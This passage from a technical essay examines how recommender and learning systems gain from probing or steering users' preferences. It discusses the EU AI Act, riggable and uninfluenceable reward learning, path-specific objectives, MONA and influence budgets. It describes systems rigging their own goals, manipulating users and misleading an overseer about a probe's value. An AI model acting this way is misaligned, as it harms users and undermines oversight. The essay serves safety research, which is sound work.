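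The duties to review and disclose experiments would be harder to escape, because they do not depend on groups. But an operator can report a probe only if it can identify one. When a recommender shows Alice a sports clip both because she may like it and because her reaction would be informative, the log records the recommendation but not the reasons for it. To comply, the operator would need the system to record how much the expected information contributed to each choice. Planners that value information only for its effect on later decisions do not normally calculate this separately, though engineers could estimate it by comparing the system's choice with the one it would make if it could not learn.

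### The EU AI Act: manipulation and real-world tests

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the DETOUR Act, is law. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect.

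A probe that the system chooses itself can fall under the ban, because the Act covers systems that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour. The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt, although according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The requirement of significant harm excludes far more probes. A few sports clips in Alice's feed are neither deceptive nor seriously harmful, even if they change her taste. According to the Act's introductory text, harms can accumulate over time. This could matter for a long series of small probes, but a regulator would have to show that the series had caused significant harm or was likely to.

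Articles 60 and 61 of the Act deal with consent to experiments, and the Act set August 2026 as their starting date. They cover real-world tests of "high-risk" AI systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, when those tests take place outside special supervised programmes. The developer must get a national authority to approve its test plan, although in some countries silence for 30 days counts as approval. A test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once by six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them.

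These safeguards would address many of the objections to the four cases, but they would apply to few systems that recommend videos or chat with users. Most such systems are not on the high-risk list, though one meant to influence how people vote would be. The articles also cover tests done before a system goes on the market, so they would not require a test plan or consent for probes by a recommender that is already in use and keeps learning from its users.

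If lawmakers extended the articles to such recommenders, users could consent to a stated range of probes, such as up to ten clips a week on unfamiliar topics for three months. They could not consent to each probe in advance, because nobody would know what the system was going to try. The duty to make decisions reversible would be harder to meet. An operator can delete a prediction about Alice or restore her old feed, but it may not be able to restore her old taste. Trying to restore it would mean influencing her again, and by then she might prefer to keep the taste the experiment gave her.

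## Designs that remove the gain from steering users

Consent rules restrict experiments on users but don't change what a system gains from them. A designer can instead change what earns the system a reward, so that it gains nothing by steering its users. Two detailed proposals do this. In one, a system that learns its goal from people cannot choose what it learns. In the other, the system gets no credit for rewards that come from changing people's preferences. Both were designed to prevent steering, not experiments, and a system that gains nothing from steering can still gain from an experiment.

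### Gaining by control and gaining by learning

Researchers distinguish these gains using *causal influence diagrams*. Each diagram has nodes for the system's decision, its score and other relevant facts, with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows into the decision node show the information available to the system when it makes the decision.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove a test for each kind of gain. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can use its influence over that variable to change its score. This is possible only if arrows in the causal diagram lead from the decision through the variable to the score. A variable can have value of information only if it is informative about the score given everything else the system knows.

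Suppose a recommender earns a reward for each click. In a causal diagram, arrows lead from Alice's feed to her taste and from her taste to her clicks, so the recommender can gain by controlling her taste. No arrow leads from the feed to how quickly her taste changes, so the recommender cannot control that speed, but it can gain by knowing it. A probe involves both variables, because the recommender changes her taste to learn how quickly it changes.

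In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who consults a weather forecast before he waters his lawn. He might want to influence the forecast, but only to make it more accurate. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls this an intervention incentive "for better information".

If a diagram has no path, there is no incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. A diagram also cannot show how strong an incentive is, so it cannot replace the arithmetic of the firm-or-malleable example.

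### A child asks a parent for career advice

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their reward function while pursuing it. In its running example, a child will become a banker or a doctor. She asks one parent which to choose, and the answer determines her career. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, so it yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. The child wants the highest reward according to whichever function she ends up with.

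Whether she can steer the outcome depends on how the parents' answers are related:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently says either with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
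| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks her own career by picking whom to ask. The case where the parents' answers are independent is harder to classify. The child cannot improve her chances by choosing one parent over the other, but if the parents happen to disagree, her career is decided by her choice of parent rather than by a fact about the world.

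In symbols, *R* is a reward function, *h* a complete history of actions and observations, *μ* a possible environment and *π* a policy:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{uninfluenceable:}&\quad P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)\\
\text{unriggable:}&\quad \sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid h]\ \text{ is the same for every }\pi
\end{aligned}
$$

The upper line requires that the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is. The learner's actions then matter only because they reveal which environment it is in. The lower line is weaker and requires only that the average of the reward functions the learner could end up with, weighted by probability, doesn't depend on its policy. This must hold from every point in the history, not just at the start.

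Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an unriggable process can still let a system gain from steering. A coin toss decides whether the system plays white or black, and it earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 1/2 chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The system still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, a recommender would leave the average taste unchanged if it turned some sports fans into cookery fans and an equal number of cookery fans into sports fans.

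Riggable learning can make a system accept a guaranteed loss of reward. Suppose the child loses 1 point under either reward function if she asks her mother. In the riggable case she still asks her mother, because that gets her 9 points and asking her father would get her only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind.

A recommender is riggable in this sense if its goal is to satisfy whatever tastes Alice ends up with. For example, if sports fans are easier to please, the recommender gains by turning her into one.

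### What would the mother have said?

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as what the learner would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, a system told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write that reward itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, it again gains nothing by writing its own.

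They tested this on a small grid. The learner starts one square from the father and two from the mother, with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. Each turn costs 0.1. The ordinary learner adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and counts both careers as equally likely if it asks neither. For the counterfactual learner, the default policy is to go to the mother, so the right career is whatever she would say:

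| What the parents will say | Ordinary learner | Its own estimate | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, unknown to the learner | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

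In the top row, the ordinary learner can already predict the mother's answer but wastes four turns getting it, because only the answer itself changes its goal. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking, because an answer would commit it to the smaller reward. The counterfactual learner does neither, and asks only when it can't already predict the answer.

### An uninfluenceable learner can still probe

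In the bottom row, though, the uninfluenceable learner does ask. It would score 4.9 on average if it took the money without asking, compared with 5.2 if it asks and then obeys. The answer adds 0.5 to the score, and the two extra turns subtract 0.2. The learner would stop asking only if each turn subtracted more than 0.25.

The learner also gains from a quicker answer. Suppose the father needs five extra turns to make up his mind. Asking him then scores 4.7, and the learner does better to take the money. If nagging him got the answer after one extra turn, asking would score 5.1. The nagging doesn't change what he says, so the learning is still uninfluenceable. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that uninfluenceable learning does not stop a system from speeding up its learning by undesirable means, and give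 the example of one that "forcefully interrogates the user".

The firm-or-malleable example meets the stricter definition. Each user's type is a fact that the system can discover but not choose. Whatever the system does, the probability it assigns to "malleable" stays at 1/2 on average. At a penalty weight of 1, probing still raises the system's expected score from 0 to 3.5.

The counterfactual method can even give the system a reason to probe. Suppose ten sports clips have brought Alice's taste for sports to 0.48, and the system's goal is to serve the taste she would have had without them. She started at about −0.5 (disliking sports) if her taste changes quickly, or at about 0.4 (already liking them) if it changes slowly. The system could find out which by showing her ten more clips, which would bring her taste to about 0.82 if it changes quickly and 0.53 if it changes slowly. Nothing in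 the system's goal penalizes this, because the extra clips do not alter what she would have liked without any.

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, a system with a counterfactual goal can have only one reason to influence the feedback it gets. That reason is to learn more from it about what the feedback would have been in the counterfactual case. They prove the same for a system that treats the user's true preferences as a fixed unknown and learns about them directly.

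One of the assumptions is that the feedback affects the world only through the system's own actions. People do not always fit this assumption. If choosing a clip makes Alice like it more, as some experiments on choice suggest, her feedback itself changes her preferences. The system might then have other reasons to influence her choices.

An uninfluenceable process also has the practical drawback that designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

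### Rewards that bypass the user's preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the system's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world, instead of writing a better reward for them. Part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

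Let *a* be an action, *U* the total reward and *Z* the user's preferences. An ordinary system considers the preferences its action would produce. A system with a path-specific objective considers the preferences that would have followed some default action *ā*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary objective:}&\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a,\,Z_{a})\,\right]\\
\text{path-specific objective:}&\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\,\right]
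\end{aligned}
$$

In the diagram, the designer has erased the arrows into Alice's preferences, so no path leads from the decision through them to the score. The system can still raise the score in other ways, such as by showing Alice something she already likes.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river:

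| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route, for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path no matter what the agent does. It therefore expects to gain nothing from the short route, so it takes the long one and gets a reward of 1. A penalty of 11 for pushing would also have worked here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be.

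The agent doesn't try to keep the person dry, either. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random 10% of the time. If this version knocks the person in by accident, it takes the short way and collects the 10. A recommender built like this would not try to make Alice a sports fan, but if it made her one by chance, it would then show her sports.

### Simulated users still drifted

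Farquhar and colleagues then tried the method on a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click become more likely to return. A population of neural networks learns to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. This selection favours networks that make users more predictable.

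The researchers changed the score that decides which networks survive, and tried three baselines for users' preferences:

- their preferences at the start;
- the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations;
- a simple rule by which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

All three slowed the drift in preferences, and the random-recommendation baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty changed about as much as before. The researchers intended this because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

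Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because these users always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topic more often. An older remedy, which moves each network to a different group of users at every step, reduced drift at first, while it slowed the networks' learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and drift increased.

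Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. A designer can show that preferences are unstable by finding one harmful example, but nobody knows how to prove that they are stable.

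### When would such a system gain from a probe?

The agent by the river shows why a path-specific objective should remove the reason to probe. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the person standing firm when barged. An ordinary agent gets 10 if the person falls in and otherwise takes the long way for 1, so it expects 5.5 from barging, compared with 1 from taking the long way at once. A path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person stays on the path. Whether they would fall makes no difference to its plan, so it gains nothing by finding out.

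If the task reward of 10 does not depend on the shift in a user's preferences, the personalised feed scores 10 and the neutral feed scores 0 for both firm and malleable users. Learning a user's type cannot change which feed the system chooses, so the system doesn't probe.

A system with this objective also shows the personalised feed to every malleable user. The expected shift is 15, compared with 1.5 for a system that has a penalty weight of 1 and probes first. The system has no reason to experiment because its score doesn't depend on how users' preferences respond to the feed. If the designer adds a penalty on users' actual shifts, the score depends on those responses again, and probing once more gains the system 3.5 points.

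Whether the system will avoid probing users depends on how engineers build it. Suppose the baseline is what each user would like after a random feed, which would turn malleable users into sports fans and leave firm ones preferring cookery. A feed that matches the baseline earns 10 points and the wrong one earns 0. Knowing a user's type is now worth 5 points, because it reveals her baseline. The objective as Farquhar and colleagues define it still gives the system no reason to test her. It replaces her preferences throughout the system's model, including in the reactions the system expects to see, so the system expects a test to reveal no more than the default action would. But if an engineer replaced preferences only in the score and let the system predict reactions realistically, the system could gain up to 5 points by testing her.

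The baseline must also not depend on the system's actions, even indirectly. If an operator kept re-estimating it from the results of the system's own tests, the system could gain by choosing tests that led to a more favorable baseline.

A path-specific objective also leaves the system a reason to learn what Alice likes now. The system can raise its score by testing whether she prefers cookery or travel. If the test happens to change her taste, the objective does not penalize the change, whereas a shift penalty would.

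### Cats, pandas and a mace

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues had already suggested a simple version of this design for recommenders. It rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, not for her actual clicks. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, gives an example of how this helps. A recommender suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as she declines one. She clicks on a cat post half the time and a panda post only 40% of the time, but once she has read one panda post, she clicks on every panda post that follows.

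Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary system shows pandas. The redesigned system chooses as if the user's original opinions stayed fixed. Pandas would then get only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats. Because this system ignores how the first panda post changes the user's opinions, it would gain nothing by testing whether that change happens.

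The comment appears under *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique in which Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that the design can fail when other variables carry the same information as preferences. Their example is a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents who wield expensive weapons, to get the losers to buy those weapons. A flashy mace is as good as a longsword but costs more. A player who loses to the mace comes to overrate it and starts to learn how to use it.

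Suppose the designer tells the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed. The system has only seen the ranking and the player's skill change together, so it can attribute the purchases to either. If it attributes them to skill, it still predicts that the mace will sell and still matches players with mace-wielders. It would then also still have a reason to learn how players respond. To separate the two causes, the designer needs data on players who learned to use the mace without overrating it. Such players may be rare and unlike the others, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks.

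The researchers who developed the diagrams agreed that a system without a control incentive can still influence people as a side effect, and they added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

### The designer still needs a model of the user

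Like a shift penalty, a path-specific objective usually requires the designer to predict how people change. The designer can avoid this by holding preferences fixed at their present values, but that is reasonable only if they would have changed little anyway. Someone must also measure the preferences, which is hard for beliefs and tastes. If the system cannot observe some of the relevant preferences, it cannot compute the objective, though a designer who knows them could.

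Experiments cannot fully supply the missing model. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, the effects their objective requires are "not identifiable from experiments". Suppose a new feed makes Alice visit more often, and the extra visits both earn clicks and change her taste. The objective requires the number of clicks the extra visits would earn if they had not changed her taste. No experiment can measure that number, because Alice cannot both make the extra visits and have the taste she would have had without them. Researchers can calculate it in a simulation, and with further assumptions they can sometimes estimate or bound it. An operator could therefore run large experiments on users to build the safeguard and still have to guess part of it.

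In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare path-specific objectives with penalties on influence. A penalty gives a system a reason to avoid influencing people, whereas a path-specific objective only removes its reason to influence them. The penalty can therefore lead a system to stop a user from developing interests that she would not have developed under the baseline. A path-specific objective gives it no reason to do this, but doesn't prevent echo chambers. Ward and colleagues suggest combining path-specific objectives with other methods, but warn that adding an impact penalty would bring back some of the bad incentives.

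They also leave the extension to many time steps for later work. This matters for probes because a system needs a second decision to use what a probe reveals, and the original tests for incentives cover only one. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues report a complete test for value of information when one system makes several decisions and remembers enough of what came before. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is an example of researchers' continued use of the diagrams for other problems.

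### Rewarding one step at a time

Because a probe is useful only later, a designer could also train the system to ignore later rewards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train systems on the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. They prove that such a system has no incentive to control any later state or reward. They define a step as ending whenever the system gets a response it could act on, so a probe and the use of its result always fall in different steps. Training therefore gives the system no reason to learn to probe unless the overseer approves of the probe. This fits the finding from control theory that a controller that plans only one step ahead never probes.

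The overseer has to judge each action without seeing how it turned out. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, the system could again learn harmful multi-step plans. The system can also still gain by misleading the overseer into thinking a probe is more useful than it is.

The method also lowers performance, because the system cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The MONA paper did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because the risks from those systems were still limited. In the firm-or-malleable example at a penalty weight of 1, an overseer who never approved a probe would leave every user with the neutral feed. If the overseer approved the probe, the result would be the same 3.5 points and the same shifts as when the system chose to probe by itself, but a person would have made the decision.

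## Two limits on planned experiments: frozen beliefs and influence budgets

A system trained to ignore later rewards, as in MONA, has no reason to plan ahead for itself. Two narrower limits let it keep planning. A designer can make the system plan as if its beliefs will never change, so that it has no reason to act to gain information. Or the designer can cap how much the system changes users' preferences, whatever its reason.

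### A central bank that learns but does not plan to learn

Central banks also do not know exactly how the economy will respond to their policies. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007) calculated how much a bank gains by planning its experiments. Their bank is unsure which of two models of the economy is true. In one, associated with the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, inflation lowers unemployment. In the other, associated with Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation does, so the bank gains nothing by planning for more inflation. According to their 2005 draft, both models fit US data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well.

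Each quarter the bank chooses a planned rate of inflation *v*. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the trade-off model, *s* the state of the economy, *r* the quarter's score and β the discount factor, with a prime marking next quarter's values. The bank can plan in two ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{planned experiments:}&\quad V(s,p)=\max_v\left\{r(s,v)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s',p')\right]\right\}\\
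\text{frozen beliefs:}&\quad W(s;p)=\max_v\left\{r(s,v)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[W(s';p)\right]\right\}
\end{aligned}
$$

A bank that plans experiments accounts for how its choice of *v* will affect its beliefs next quarter. A bank with frozen beliefs plans as if its current *p* will never change. It still updates *p* by Bayes' rule when new data arrive, then plans as if the new value were permanent.

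Cogley and colleagues set β at 0.995 per quarter, which makes the bank patient and so favours experiments. They gave inflation a tenth of the weight of unemployment in the bank's losses. The table shows the median number of quarters before the bank is 99% sure of the true model, starting with unemployment at its natural rate:

| True model | Initial probability of a trade-off | Planned experiments | Frozen beliefs |
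|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| No trade-off | 50% | 87 | 93 |
| Trade-off | 1% | 247 | 267 |
| No trade-off | 99% | 97 | 107 |

Planned experiments shortened the wait by about 10% on average and reduced the bank's total expected loss by well under 1%. Cogley and colleagues explain that random shocks to the economy already gave the bank plenty of unintended experiments. Its ordinary policy often helped too, because a bank that believes in the trade-off varies inflation as unemployment rises and falls.

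A bank that is almost sure there is no trade-off keeps inflation near zero and can learn only from the shocks. If it is wrong, it typically takes more than 60 years to find out. A recommender that shows everyone a neutral feed is in much the same position.

The gain from planned experiments also depended on how much the bank cared about inflation. The gain rose significantly when Cogley and colleagues increased the weight on inflation from 0.1 to 1, because the bank then varied inflation less for ordinary reasons and so learned less by accident. At a weight of 16, the gain was smaller than at either 0.1 or 1, because the bank kept planned inflation very low whether or not it planned experiments.

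Frozen beliefs can prolong a mistaken policy. In simulations with a weight of 1, where no trade-off existed but the initial belief put a 25% probability on one, average inflation over ten years was 44% higher with frozen beliefs than with planned experiments. The experiments lowered inflation sooner but made it about a third more variable.

Lucas thought grand social experiments "best admired at a distance". Cogley and colleagues suggest a possible reason for this caution, which is that the best experiment is hard to compute and many badly designed experiments do worse than not experimenting. The central bank they study has an easy task because it knows both models exactly and one of them is true. *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Experimentation* studies a policymaker who fears that both models are wrong. The same concern applies to a recommender whose model leaves out users whose preferences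 change slowly.

### Frozen beliefs in the firm-or-malleable example

A recommender with frozen beliefs counts only the probe's immediate effect on its score. At a penalty weight of 1, that effect is a loss of 1.5, so the recommender stays with the neutral feed and learns nothing. At a weight of 0.5, it shows everyone the personalised feed, and the expected shift is ten times as large as with a planned probe.

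That tenfold increase assumes that the system cannot correct itself during the run. Suppose it can revise its choice every week, and that the personalised feed runs for ten weeks, earns 1 point a week and shifts a malleable user by 3 each week. At a weight of 0.5, the first week has an expected score of 0.25 points, so the system starts the feed. By the end of that week it has observed which users moved. Each further week of the feed would lose an expected 0.5 points for each of those users, so it switches them to the neutral feed. The expected shift is 1.5, the same as with a planned probe. The average score is 4.75, higher than the 4.25 from probing first, because the system also earns the feed's reward during the week in which it learns the user's type.

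With weekly revision, frozen beliefs prevent experiments only at weights above 2/3, where a probe would increase the shift. At lower weights, the system learns from ordinary service what it would have learned from a probe. The tenfold increase returns if the system commits to one feed for all ten weeks, or if users' preferences don't visibly change until after the ten weeks.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, prove when a learner that never explores can get stuck repeating an inferior action forever. They assume a finite set of hypotheses, one of them true, and average rewards that never change. The learner can get stuck if the true hypothesis has a *decoy*, a false hypothesis that recommends an inferior action but correctly predicts that action's average reward. The probability of getting stuck can be very small. If there is no decoy, the learner's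 average loss shrinks towards zero.

When a user is firm, the hypothesis that she is malleable is a decoy, because it recommends the neutral feed and correctly predicts a score of 0. When she is malleable, the hypothesis that she is firm is not a decoy, because it predicts a score of 10 for the personalised feed and the true score at a weight of 1 is −20. A frozen-belief system can therefore leave firm users with a worse feed indefinitely. For a rule meant to limit influence, this is a better failure than keeping malleable users on the personalised feed, which the system will not do once it has seen them react.

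### When varied users make experiments unnecessary

If each user visits only once, planning with frozen beliefs amounts to the *greedy algorithm*, which always picks the option that looks best now. Current users are spared the burden of exploring for later ones, but the algorithm may learn too little. Raghavan and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which it learns enough.

In their model, a list of numbers describes each option for each user, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are unknown but the same for everyone. The descriptions also vary slightly at random from user to user, which lets ordinary data replace experimental data. For example, suppose an option's description lies halfway between those of two options the system has already tried. The system can simulate a trial of that option by averaging the two rewards and adding a little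 noise, and the result has exactly the same distribution as the reward from a real trial.

With enough variety in every direction, the system can reconstruct the data of any experiment in this way. If the greedy algorithm takes in data in batches of *Y* users, it has at least as much information after *T* users as any exploring algorithm has after *T*/*Y*. Halving the size of the random variation requires batches about four times as large.

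Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, add that such problems can still be hard. If the random variation changes all of a user's options together, every algorithm's total loss can grow as fast as the square root of the number of users. If it changes each option separately, the greedy algorithm's loss grows no faster than the cube root. For a million users, ignoring constants, the loss could reach 1,000 in the first case but at most 100 in the second.

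*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits (2017)* proposes a compromise called Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedily and explores only if the data it has observed suggest that it needs to.

These guarantees do not carry over directly to preferences that change. In the model of Raghavan and colleagues, each round typically involves a new user, whereas Alice is a returning user, and yesterday's feed has changed what she likes today. *Influencing Bandits (2024)* warns that exploration may lead users to prefer other options and that exploitation may reinforce weak preferences. The greedy algorithm can therefore still steer people, even though it avoids deliberate tests.

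Part of the argument might still hold if the system treated a month with one user as a single round and measured how far her preferences moved. Cookery fans, sports fans and people with mixed tastes would get different feeds simply because their tastes differ. If one rule governed how all of them change, and the system knew the general form of that rule, it could learn the rule without a planned experiment. Slivkins and colleagues likewise conclude that greedy learning seems to need both varied users and a known form.

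Variety in users' tastes is not enough for the system to learn from if a heavy penalty leads it to treat everyone alike. At a weight of 1, the system personalises a user's feed only if it estimates the chance that she is malleable at below one third. Suppose it can identify a group in which that chance is 20%, while for everyone else it is 50%. It learns from the first group and shows the others the neutral feed. This learning helps the others only if some shared rule links the two groups, and in the meantime the preferences of the malleable fifth of the first group are shifted.

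### Budgets for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose to limit influence directly, by capping the distance *d* between a user's expected preferences θ at each time *t* under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta(t)&=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)\\
\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)&\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t
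\end{aligned}
$$

Here *B* is the *influence budget*, and δ_max is the cap at each step. A longer-lasting shift uses more of the budget, since a gap of 3 that lasts ten steps counts as 30. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change. But Δ(*t*) measures the gap from the baseline, not the change since the previous step, so a user could still move the whole permitted distance at once.

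Suppose the budget is 2, and a probe's effect on a malleable user lasts for one step. The probe shifts a malleable user by 3 and a firm user by 0, for an average of 1.5, so the budget allows it. The personalised feed exceeds the budget because its expected shift is at least 15.

The budget can therefore give the system a reason to probe. Suppose the system maximises its task reward within the budget and faces no other penalty. With a budget of 15 for a single step, it can show everyone the personalised feed and earn 10 points per user. With a smaller budget, probing is the most efficient use of the permitted shift, because it earns 5 points per user for an expected shift of 1.5. Even a budget of 0.5 would let the system probe a third of its users, chosen at random. A heavy enough penalty deters every probe in this example, but an average budget above zero only limits how many users the system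 probes.

Kanwal and Tran's formula also averages users' preferences before measuring their distance from the baseline. If a feed moved half of all users 30 points towards sports and the other half 30 points away from it, the average would match the baseline and the feed would use none of the budget. Measuring the distance for each user and then averaging would give 30 points.

A designer could instead apply the budget to every type that a user might be. The probe would then break a budget of 2, because it shifts a malleable user by 3. A smaller probe would fit within the budget, but if it were even slightly fallible, no result could justify the personalised feed, because a user who seemed firm might still be malleable and shift by 30. The system would therefore have no reason to run the probe, and everyone would get the neutral feed.

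Checking either kind of budget requires knowing the preference dynamics, which are unknown. If the system believes half of its users are malleable, it forecasts an average shift of 1.5 from the probe. If nine in ten actually are, the true average is 2.7, which is over the budget. Slow users can make the error far larger because the forecast leaves out their later shifts.

Where preferences are hidden, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation. An operator could measure this by putting one group on each policy, but only after both groups had used the feeds, which is itself an experiment. Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the size of the budget, the cap, the distance measure and the baseline.

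### Guarantees from conservative exploration

Some algorithms can stay within a limit even while they are still learning. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. If μ₀ is the average reward of the company's default option and μ(*s*) that of the option it uses in round *s*, the constraint is:

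$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(s)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t$$

With α at 0.1 and a default that earns 1, each round of the default adds 0.1 to a reserve. An experiment that might earn nothing could use up 0.9, so the algorithm has to play the default nine times before its first such experiment. Later it can experiment more often if the alternatives turn out well. Before each experiment, it checks that the reserve will not run out, using a cautious estimate of the results so far.

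Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm meets the constraint with high probability in every round. The extra loss from this caution is roughly proportional to 1/α, so halving the permitted shortfall α roughly doubles the extra loss. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better.

This constraint protects the company's revenue, but not its users' preferences. If sports fans click more, turning Alice into one adds to the reserve and allows more experiments. To protect her, the designer would have to include the change in her preferences in the reward, and the cautious estimates would then have to cover the worst plausible response to a probe.

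The baseline might be easier to estimate. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits (2016)* assumes at first that a company knows how its existing strategy performs, because the company has so much data on it. Similarly, data from users who stay on the existing feed would show how preferences develop under that feed. But using this baseline means accepting however much the existing feed already steers users' preferences.

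Wu and colleagues also assume that average rewards stay fixed. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*. In their model, the reward from an item depends partly on how earlier items have changed the user's preferences.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) explains why such changes make safe experiments harder. An action can look safe for one step but lead to a state from which the system cannot get back above the limit. Returning to the default may not rebuild the reserve either, because the default now starts from a different state. If ten sports clips have put Alice off cookery, her old cookery feed will no longer earn as much as it did.

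Their algorithm checks a whole policy before using it, and uses the default if the check fails. The proof assumes that the system will eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. For a recommender, this means assuming that no change in a user's preferences is permanent. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover experiments that change users permanently, which is where they most need it.

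A running total also lets good results for some people offset bad results for others. According to *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints (2023)*, earlier methods limited only the cumulative loss, whereas the paper's own method limits the loss in every episode. If each episode is one user's time on the platform, a limit per episode comes closer to protecting each person.

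### Asking, volunteers and a cap on tests

Simpler rules do not require forecasting how anyone's preferences will change. The platform can ask users which type they are before it tests them, test only people who agree, or cap the share of users it tests. The table compares these rules in the firm-or-malleable example at a penalty weight of 1. It assumes that users judge their own type correctly 80% of the time, and that 60% of firm users but only 20% of malleable ones volunteer. The system gives the neutral feed to everyone it neither tests nor judges to be firm.

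| Rule | Average score | Average shift | Largest shift for one user |
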